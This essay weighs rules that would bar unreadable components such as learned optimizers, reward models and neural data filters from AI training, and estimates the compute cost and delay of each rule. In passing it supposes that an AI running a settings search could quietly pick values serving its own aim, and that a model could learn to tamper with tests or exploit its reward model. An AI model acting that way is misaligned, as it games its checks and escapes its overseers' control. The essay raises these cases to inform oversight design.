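A search chooses settings by a score, so it can't distinguish between two mixtures with the same score, even if one makes the model less honest. People might then adopt a readable value that has a harmful effect nobody measured. Researchers have also found that innocuous-looking training data can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody would expect from reading it.

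An engineer who picks 40% by hand is just as ignorant of such effects, so the objection applies to manual choices as well as automated search. But a search tries many more options, which gives it more chances to find one that scores well for a bad reason. And if an AI system runs the search, it could in principle choose among equally good options to serve an aim of its own.

That freedom is much smaller for a short list of settings than for a network. Fourteen settings, each with three significant digits, allow about $10^{41}$ combinations, ignoring where the decimal points go. A learned optimizer with 2,400 weights of 32 bits each has 76,800 bits, so the number of possible combinations is more than 23,000 digits long. Most of those combinations would be useless and many would behave alike, but a network still has far more room for behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

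By this measure, however, some artifacts that the narrow rule allows are worse than the networks it forbids. A fastText classifier with a million word weights has about 400 times as many weights as that optimizer. It is easier to trust only because each weight belongs to a word, while the weights in a neural network have no such labels. If someone had adjusted the classifier's weights to discard pages that mention a certain company, a reviewer could look up the company's name. The third premise is more convincing as a claim about what people can search for than as a guarantee that readable parts are harmless.

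### Is it worth reading the recipe for an opaque model?

A sceptic could accept all three premises and still see little point in the rule, because training produces an opaque network anyway. Even someone who has read every line of the pipeline can't predict how the finished model will behave.

People who can read the reward know what training encourages, even if they don't know how the model will respond. For example, a reviewer who sees that a coding reward depends only on passing tests has reason to suspect that the model will learn to tamper with them. A readable pipeline also makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. If a model turns out to favour one political party, investigators can read a word table to check whether it discards the other party's pages.

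Both replies concern data and rewards much more than update rules. Someone can read AdamW's entire formula and learn almost nothing about whether a model will be honest. If reading the pipeline protects people mainly by showing them what training encourages, then forbidding learned optimizers gains less than forbidding reward models. Forbidding learned optimizers may still be a sensible precaution while developers give up so little by it, particularly since a network that controls every parameter might have effects nobody has thought of.

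The narrow rule also creates a problem for human judgment. If a developer replaces a reward model with human raters, nobody can read the raters' brains or calculate what score they will give a new answer, so the raters fail the prediction test just as the network does.

Human raters still have some advantages over reward models. They can explain their scores, ask what an instruction means and report that an answer seems designed to trick them. Different raters are also less likely to share the same blind spot than copies of one network. But people's explanations of their own judgments are often wrong, and a rater who is tired or badly paid may not notice much. A regulator who forbids reward models but allows raters should therefore acknowledge relying on human accountability as well as legibility.

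### Whether approval needs reasons

Supporters of the broad rule think the narrow rule requires too little. Bodkin and colleagues argue that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They don't say whether comprehension includes the reasons for a value found by search, but their argument extends naturally to those reasons. A reviewer who knows what a setting does, but not why it is a good choice, can only confirm that the search picked it.

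Developers who know the reason for a choice can better tell when it will stop working. For example, a search on small models might find that making mathematics 10% of the training text scores best, because mathematics helps and 10% is as much as the developer can use without repetition. A developer who knows this reason, and not just the score, can see that a larger or longer run may have to repeat the same pages, and can reconsider the figure beforehand.

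Engineers who design a machine usually divide it into parts and know what each part is for. They often reject a design they can't explain, even if it works, because they will have to repair it and build on it later. An automated search keeps whatever scores best, whether or not anyone can explain it. People who want an explanation have to look for it afterwards, and there may not be a simple one.

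This is a serious problem for large neural networks but a smaller one for the artifacts that the broad rule would forbid. Nobody could have explained Chen and colleagues' winning program when the search ended, but it was short enough for people to simplify and mostly understand. Design is also more like search in practice, since engineers copy what worked before, try things out and keep small improvements. But engineers often learn something from a failed trial about why the design failed.

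### Discovery and justification

It may also be a mistake to require an explanation of how a search found its result. Philosophers of science have long distinguished between discovering a claim and justifying it, and Duede (2022) applies this distinction to scientists' use of AI. An opaque network can help scientists discover a result without weakening it, as long as they justify it in some other way.

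In one example Duede discusses, mathematicians suspected that the geometry of a knot was connected to an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time. Then they identified the three measurements that mattered most to the network and used them to guess a formula. The guess failed in some unusual cases, so they corrected it and proved the corrected version. People can check the proof without understanding the network or even knowing about it.

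In the other case, geologists wanted to predict where aftershocks would occur after an earthquake. A network did much better than the existing theory, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.583. When they compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities, they found that three quantities they had not considered relevant accounted for nearly all of the variation in the predictions. They could then use those quantities to improve the theory and test it in the ordinary way.

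A search for an update rule also belongs to discovery. Afterwards, people need independent grounds for using the result. Wen and colleagues provided such grounds for the claim that Lion trains language models nearly as efficiently as AdamW, by tuning both rules separately and comparing them. That comparison would be equally good evidence however Lion had been found. It is better evidence than the score from the original search, but it doesn't explain Lion's constants or show that Lion has no harmful side effects, which would take different tests.

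A running network, by contrast, remains in use after the discovery. When a quality classifier drops a document, its score is the only justification, and this is true of every document it drops. Mizrahi's *AI4Science and the Context Distinction* proposes that scientists use black boxes for discovery but not for justification. If regulators applied this guideline to training pipelines, they would have something close to the narrow rule, but a searched artifact would also need a test that was not used in the search.

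The guideline also suggests how a developer could keep some of a network's benefits. The network could flag documents to drop, and a written rule or a person could make the decision. The network could also help people discover a better written rule, as the earthquake network helped geologists improve their theory.

### Settings that people choose by trial

One objection to the broad rule is that people already choose many settings, such as the learning rate, by trying different values. If the rule covers only automated searches, a developer may use a learning rate of 0.003 when an engineer found it in ten trials but not when software found it in the same ten trials, even though the evidence for it is the same.

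This would also make the rule easy to evade. An engineer could look at the software's answer, repeat the last few trials by hand and report the value as a human choice. Regulators could close the loophole by requiring reasons for every setting, however it was chosen, but that would forbid much ordinary practice. They would also have to decide how detailed the reasons must be. Most engineers could explain why a learning rate shouldn't be enormous or tiny, but few could explain why it should be 0.003 rather than 0.002.

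A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any number, and a developer under pressure to start training would be tempted to accept it. The broad rule could therefore lead developers to file explanations that nobody believes.

Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to give reasons that predict something the search didn't measure. Suppose a developer says that a slow running average works well because it smooths out the noise in small batches of text. If so, a faster average should do just as well when the batches are larger. Checking this takes only a few extra training runs, and a made-up reason would often fail the test. Requiring this for every setting would be too burdensome, but it might be reasonable for a few important ones.

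DO-178B, an older version of the aviation software standard, requires a design description to include the rationale for design decisions, but only those traceable to a safety-related requirement, according to a list reproduced in Johnson's *Software Development*. A similar rule for AI might require reasons for the terms of a reward function or the sources of training text, but not for the number of layers. Deciding which choices affect safety would be harder for AI than for aviation software, because any of them might, but it seems better than treating all choices alike.

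### What a comprehension audit would ask about each kind

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that would test the people who use these parts. They don't discuss how the scheme would apply to running networks or searched artifacts, so what follows is an inference from their rubric.

Under the scheme, teams must explain very little about the insides of their models but a great deal about their design decisions. A team fails if it is "unable to justify" its architecture, datasets, approach to optimization or other important design decisions. To pass the part on process, it must explain how and why it made changes and which tradeoffs it considered.

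These standards could produce a strange result. Suppose one team uses a learned optimizer and another uses data proportions from an automated search:

| Auditor's question | Team with the learned optimizer | Team with the searched proportions |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do in a new situation? | "We would have to run it." | "We can calculate that." |
| Why did you choose it? | "It did best in our tests." | "It did best in our tests." |
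| Why does it have these particular numbers? | "Nobody can explain a network's weights." | "We don't know." |

The last answer in the middle column is acceptable if the auditor regards the weights as model internals. The last answer in the right-hand column could count as failing to justify a decision about datasets. The auditor might therefore be harder on the team whose component is easier to read.

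Two parts of the proposal make this less likely. The auditor in the fictional example accepts weights the team had tuned, so a good test result may be enough justification. The rubric also expects a team to explain how its software behaves in edge cases, how it can fail and why it works. A team with a learned optimizer would struggle to answer those questions, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether the auditor treated the optimizer as software.

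Bodkin and colleagues could remove the ambiguity by limiting the lenient standard to the model that the developer is training. A network that helps train it would then count as part of the design, and the developer would have to explain it as thoroughly as any other optimizer, which few could do. The audit would therefore come close to enforcing the narrow rule without naming any component in advance.

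### Rules between the two

Regulators could exempt networks that run inside training if they are below a certain size. Segerie and Gédéon propose something similar for whole AI systems in *Constructability*, where they suggest building them from readable code and a few small networks with narrow tasks. They tested the idea on pictures of one kind of flower. Separate networks, each with fewer than 1,000 parameters, learned to recognize petals, central discs, leaves and stems, and another small network combined their results.

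The combined system was right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary network with about 1,000 parameters reached 92%. One advantage of building the system from small parts was that Segerie and Gédéon could replace the petal network with a separately trained one without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The prototype also shows that a developer could easily get around a size limit by connecting many small networks into a large one, so the limit would have to apply to the whole chain.

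The number of inputs is probably a better criterion for an exemption than the number of weights. With two inputs, a developer can test 100 values of each and map the network's behaviour with 10,000 evaluations. With 39 inputs, the same grid would need $10^{78}$ evaluations. Once developers have a map, they can often replace the network with a formula, as Lu and colleagues did, or use the map itself as a lookup table. Exempting networks with very few inputs would therefore do little harm, but it would also make little difference.

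A second compromise would allow networks that the developer has frozen and tested. Freezing ensures that the training run uses the network the developer tested, provided the developer also fixes any memory the network carries between steps. This works reasonably well for a classifier that processes a fixed collection of documents, because the developer can test it on those documents. It works badly for a reward model, because the answers it scores change during training even if the network doesn't. Developers could retest a reward model at intervals on the latest answers and stop training when its scores diverge from human ratings. This would catch many failures, but only after the model being trained had begun to learn from them.

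Regulators might instead require a readable fallback. A developer who used a learned optimizer would have to keep Muon ready and switch to it if the loss rose above a limit set in advance. The code could also compare the two optimizers' updates at every step and reject any learned update whose direction differed too much from Muon's. This would guard against sudden failures, but many small deviations in the same direction could still add up.

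A fallback needs a warning sign that people can read. For optimizers, the loss is a fairly good one. Reward models have nothing as good, because when a model learns to exploit its reward model, the rewards go up and the usual measure of success looks excellent. Reward models for conversation also have no readable substitute. For data filters, a developer could use fastText as the fallback and have people read a sample of the documents on which it disagrees with the neural classifier, since those are the documents where the unreadable part makes a difference.

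For searched artifacts, the simplest compromise is to round the values. Rounding fourteen settings from three significant digits to one cuts the number of possible combinations from about $10^{41}$ to about $10^{13}$, which leaves much less room for a person or an AI system to fine-tune a value for a hidden purpose. Many values would still work after rounding, as one of Lion's constants did when Chen and colleagues rounded it.

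Rounding 0.899 to 0.9 doesn't explain the value. Rounding can also ruin a part whose numbers depend on each other. For example, Muon's polynomial turns a strength of 1 into 3.4445 − 4.775 + 2.0315 = 0.701. Rounding the three constants to 3, −5 and 2 would make the result zero, and the update would lose that direction.

A regulator could use this sensitivity. If a developer can round a setting without changing the results, many other values would have worked as well, and there is little to explain. If rounding makes the model noticeably worse, the exact value matters, and the developer should have to find out why before using it in a large training run.

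## How the choice of rule changes the estimated cost

Whichever exemptions a regulator adopts, how much extra compute developers would have to buy depends on what a forbidden component adds to training and what the rule lets them use in its place.

### Cost as a ratio

Suppose a developer with no filter needs 1.5 times as much compute as one with a neural quality classifier, and 1.4 times as much as one with a readable table of word weights. The classifier then has a compute multiplier of 1.5 and the table has one of 1.4. If a rule forbids the classifier, the developer switches to the table, and the cost is

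$$\frac{M_{\text{forbidden}}}{M_{\text{substitute}}} = \frac{1.5}{1.4} \approx 1.07.$$

The developer needs about 7% more compute. Anyone who charged the rule with the classifier's whole multiplier would report 50%.

The two multipliers must be measured against the same baseline, at the same model size and with the same measure of performance. If the substitute outperforms the forbidden component, as Muon outperformed the learned optimizers at 1.3 billion parameters, the cost is 1, because the developer would have chosen the substitute anyway.

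The ratio is undefined if no amount of extra compute can make up for the missing component, which may be true of reward models for conversation. It also undervalues components that keep very large training runs from failing, because they would seem to add almost nothing in a small test where nothing was about to fail. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) argues that much research on models was useful mainly because it stopped gradients from exploding and memory from running out, which let developers train at a scale that had been impractical.

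### Several components at once

If a rule forbids three components with costs of 1.07, 1.10 and 1.02, and their effects are independent, the total cost is the product, 1.20. But effects are often not independent. If two filters remove the same spam and each improves results by a factor of 1.3 on its own, together they still improve results by 1.3, not 1.69. Removing one has no effect because the other still removes the spam, but removing both has a cost of 1.3. When components overlap like this, a researcher who tests each one by adding it alone to a bare pipeline will overestimate the total cost, and one who tests each by removing it alone from a full pipeline will underestimate it.

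*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of overlap. The researchers trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and varied one improvement at a time. Most improvements, including the choice of optimizer, raised efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older recurrent design that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

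Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research for improvements they couldn't test. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, were worth a factor of about 2, better tokenizers a factor of 1.68, and better data a factor of at most 3. They consider the tokenizer and data figures highly uncertain.

Patel and Han estimated a much larger figure for data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, switching from the oldest data to the newest gave a 12.0-fold gain, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these gives about 44-fold, but switching both at once gave only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

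People designed most of the model improvements in these studies and can read them, so neither rule would prohibit them. The 12.0 for data includes larger crawls and better text extraction as well as filtering, so it doesn't measure the value of a quality classifier, let alone the loss from replacing a neural classifier with a readable one.

Components can also depend on each other. When Huang and colleagues trained image models, their learned optimizers needed much stronger augmentation (random distortion of the training images) than AdamW did. The learned optimizers tended to overfit with the settings that suited AdamW, and AdamW got worse with theirs. The measured gap between two optimizers therefore depends on whether the researcher retunes the rest of the training setup for each one.

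Reflection AI dealt with such interactions by periodically bundling many proposed changes and testing them together on a larger model. A similar experiment would give the best estimate of how much extra compute a rule requires. One team would build the best pipeline it could under the rule, another would do the same without the rule, and they would compare the compute each needed to reach the same performance.

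### From extra compute to delay

Developers steadily find ways to train equally good models with less compute. If efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ a year, it grows by $g^t$ in $t$ years. A developer who needs $M$ times as much compute can wait until $g^t = M$ instead of buying more chips, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

With $M = 1.07$ and $g = 3$, that is 0.062 years, or about 22 days.

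Estimates of $g$ vary widely. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses results from a public contest to train a model the size of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Efficiency grew by a factor of 1.61 a year with the data held fixed, and by about 2.2 with a rough allowance for better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, about 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of ability.

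| Source | Yearly growth | Delay from a cost of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 4.9 months |
| Gundlach, from the speed contest | 1.61, or 2.2 with better data | 4.6 or 2.8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 2.9 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6 | 3.2–1.2 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1.0 month |
| MIRI | 60 | 0.5 months |

These estimates measure different things, so even close agreement between them can mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates that the required compute halves every six to eight months. Two are about training and the third is about the price of running a finished model, so their similar results don't confirm one another.

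The highest figures are the least suitable for a legibility rule. A developer can reach an existing level of ability with very little compute by training on a stronger model's answers, but the narrow rule forbids this method, and the method doesn't help the developer that already has the strongest model. A growth rate of 3, which Epoch AI attributes to a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, is probably closer to what a leading developer could achieve under the rule. Ho's growth rate of 10 is a reasonable second case.

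Developers also keep buying more and better hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, and rounds their product down to 10. If all three trends continue under the rule, a cost of 1.2 delays a developer by one month, compared with two months if only algorithms improve ($g = 3$).

The formula may be too optimistic in assuming that the rule causes a one-time loss and does not slow later progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) attributes most recent gains to data, and Ho thinks machine-written text and distillation are the strongest part of that case. If so, a ban on teachers could also slow future gains. If growth fell from a factor of 3 a year to 2.8, then after five years the developer would need 1.41 times as much compute as an unrestricted rival and would be nearly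 four months behind, with the gap still widening.

A lasting slowdown would matter even more if AI research began to speed itself up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models when progress would keep accelerating with hardware and the number of researchers held fixed. One condition is that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the amount of automated research a given stock of compute can supply. The central estimate of this return is 1.07 doublings, just above the threshold of 1, so a rule that permanently lowered it by 7% could prevent the acceleration. But the 95% interval, 0.45 to 2.52, is too wide to tell whether a rule would make that difference.

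### Costs by component

The next table lists the evidence for each component. A cost of 1 means no loss, and an empty cell means there is no usable figure.

| Component | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Best permitted substitute | Measured cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Muon | About 1.00 | Moderate, up to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Neural quality classifiers | Forbidden | Forbidden | fastText trained on the same labels | 1.06–1.20 | Weak, inferred from one company's tests |
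| Reward models | Forbidden | Forbidden | Programs that check answers, human raters | | |
| Teachers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Human text, reinforcement learning | About 33 for one small copy | Weak, and leaves out the teacher's own training |
| Searched architectures | Allowed | Forbidden if unexplained | Architectures designed by people | | |
| Searched hyperparameters | Allowed | Forbidden if unexplained | Values from a simple fitted formula | Up to about 1.03 | Weak, one model size |
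| Searched data proportions | Allowed | Forbidden if unexplained | Proportions tuned by people | About 1 | Weak, one comparison |
| Generated code | Allowed once people understand it | Also needs reasons if it came from a search | Code that people write themselves | | |

Two of these figures started as differences in loss. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$, where $C$ is compute. On that curve, a small difference in loss $\Delta L$ is worth a fraction

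$$\frac{\Delta L}{0.093\,(L-1.9)}$$

of the compute. Celo2's lead of 0.00048 over Muon, at a loss of 3.356, comes to about 0.35%. Wen and colleagues' formula for hyperparameters gave a loss within 0.003 of full tuning, which near a loss of 3 is worth up to about 3%. The curve comes from different data, so these conversions show only the rough size of the effect.

The figure for teachers needs the most care. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller copy of the language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Without its teacher, DistilBERT might have needed about 33 times as much compute. But someone had to train BERT first. If training BERT takes 1 unit of compute, a developer who makes $n$ smaller copies uses $1 + 0.03n$ units with distillation and perhaps $n$ units without it. Ten copies would then take about 7.7 times as much compute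 without distillation as with it. For a single copy the ratio is 0.97, so distillation saves nothing unless the developer wanted the large model anyway.

A ban on teacher models would therefore be very expensive for a company that sells many small models. It would matter less for the largest model in a new generation, which has no stronger model to copy. But its developer might still want to merge specialist versions of it, as Reflection AI did, and the cost of giving that up is unknown.

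### How definitions move the total

The narrow rule's estimated cost is between 1.06 and 1.20, counting only components with a usable figure and excluding teachers. Almost all of this comes from neural quality classifiers. The range may be too high for a whole model, because the classifier tests covered only English web text.

The range also depends on treating a linear classifier as readable. If a regulator decided that nobody can really read a million word weights, the developer would also lose fastText and have only hand-written filters left. Reflection AI's in-house classifier was 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's fastText, but the experiment didn't include a pipeline without any classifier. If DCLM's fastText is 1.5 to 3 times as efficient as hand-written filters, the estimated cost would be a factor of 2.0 to 4.1. The 3 is Gundlach and colleagues' upper figure for better data.

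The same question arises under the broad rule, because it requires reasons as well as readability. A developer can explain why words common in good explanations should raise a document's score, but not why each word has its particular weight. On these figures, the broad rule requires about 3% more compute than the narrow one if the general reason is enough, but it could require several times as much if it isn't.

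The narrow rule's estimated cost should exclude the gains from tuning the learning rate and from DoReMi's data proportions, because the rule permits both. Tuning the learning rate made training up to twice as fast in Wen and colleagues' tests, and DoReMi's data proportions saved a factor of 2.6, but both figures come from comparisons with untuned defaults. Multiplying them into the narrow rule's cost would raise it to between 5.5 and 6.2.

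| Assumption | Total | Delay at 3 a year | Delay at 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 1.06–1.20 | 0.6–2.0 months | 0.3–1.0 months |
| Broad rule, general reasons accepted | 1.09–1.24 | 1.0–2.3 months | 0.5–1.1 months |
| Narrow rule, with linear classifiers also forbidden | 2.0–4.1 | 8–15 months | 4–7 months |
| Narrow rule, wrongly charged for searched settings | 5.5–6.2 | 19–20 months | 9–10 months |

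The same mistake can occur within a single component. Reflection AI sorted web pages into quality levels with its classifier, then tried several schedules for repeating the better pages more often. The best schedule was about 10% more efficient than repeating all the retained pages equally. A schedule is a short list of numbers with an obvious purpose, so a developer could keep it and use it with fastText's ranking. Someone who compared the finished pipeline with a plain one would credit the neural classifier with this gain too.

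### Scale

Nearly all the evidence comes from models much smaller than those a regulator would worry about, and a component's value can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 models, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers. Similarly, a forbidden component that only matched its substitute in small tests might outperform it in a large run.

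There are reasons to doubt that this is common. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. In the same experiments, newer improvements to the transformer had about the same value at every size tested, as did the choice between Adam and plain gradient descent. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for the effect in data on existing models by testing whether extra compute improved newer models more than older ones. All the estimates suggested that it did, but none was statistically significant.

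*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that gains may also grow with scale because developers were planning large runs and found methods that suited them. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have found methods that suit small runs instead. Similarly, developers who couldn't use running networks under a legibility rule might put more work into readable substitutes, so a comparison with today's substitutes may overstate the rule's long-run cost.

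For data filters, the cost probably falls as compute grows, since Mohri and colleagues found that large models eventually did better without filters. Patel and Han also expect data quality to matter less for large models, because they have room to learn from mediocre text. They add that leading developers train on up to 100 times more text than is optimal for their training compute, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A strict filter would make such a developer repeat the same pages dozens of times.

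Reflection AI made its small tests more realistic by giving the small models less data, in proportion to their shorter training, so that they repeated each source about as often as the full-sized model would.

### Benchmarks and baselines

A component's multiplier also depends on how researchers measure performance. In Patel and Han's tests, models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, seemed to do much worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages. Their benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so they would have missed much of what the Pile teaches. Gundlach describes the opposite problem with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Models trained on it matched GPT-2's score on one benchmark with perhaps a third to a tenth of the text, but the collection may just resemble that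 benchmark more closely.

A quality classifier could be worth 1.35 on general web text and nothing on code. A developer that mainly sells a programming assistant would then lose less by giving up the classifier than one that sells a general chatbot. A single estimate for the whole industry would not show this difference.

Weak baselines usually make a rule look more harmful to training than it is, as Wen and colleagues' comparison of carefully tuned optimizers showed. Gundlach and colleagues cite work in which even plain gradient descent, which researchers long considered unsuitable for transformers, came close to Adam with the right settings. But they couldn't get it to work with large batches, so a substitute may perform well only under certain conditions.

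An old baseline can also make progress appear where there is none. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way but trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. Someone who forecasts that a forbidden component will become more valuable every year should therefore compare it with a current substitute rather than a method developers have already abandoned.

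### Time spent explaining

The broad rule also takes up people's time, which a compute multiplier leaves out. Using the delay formula in reverse, waiting $t$ years is equivalent to needing $g^t$ times as much compute. At a growth rate of 3, a two-week wait for an explanation is equivalent to needing 1.04 times as much, which is more than the estimated value of fully tuned hyperparameters. It would make sense for a developer to wait at most about ten days to keep a component worth 3%. If the explanation would take longer, the developer would use a value that people can already justify. Explanations cause less delay if people can work on them while the developer prepares the data.

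Some optimizer settings are easy to explain. Reflection AI's Beam uses 0.857375 for the setting that controls how quickly the influence of past gradients fades. That value is exactly 0.95³, although it looks like the output of a search, and 0.95 is a common choice for this setting. Beam's batches contain three times $2^{24}$ tokens, so the value was probably cubed because each step covers three times as much text as in an earlier recipe and the influence of past gradients should fade three times as fast. Other values, such as the slow running average that the search for Lion produced, have remained unexplained for years.

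Generated code could add the most to the estimated cost under either rule, because people must understand it before a developer uses it. Kwa (2026), at METR, argues that if Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before, with no loss of quality or concision, then coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to one large OpenAI project merged very demanding code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

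Suppose that coding agents have doubled research output, that efficiency improves in proportion to that output, and that reading all the code would cancel the gain. A year of work under the rule would then produce only as much progress as six months without it, a far greater loss than a one-time factor of 1.2. This is close to a worst case, because researchers also have to wait for experiments, which faster coding doesn't shorten, and the rule covers only code in the training pipeline. But the total may depend more on how much of the generated code people would have to read, and how quickly they could read it, than on all the optimizers and classifiers in the table.
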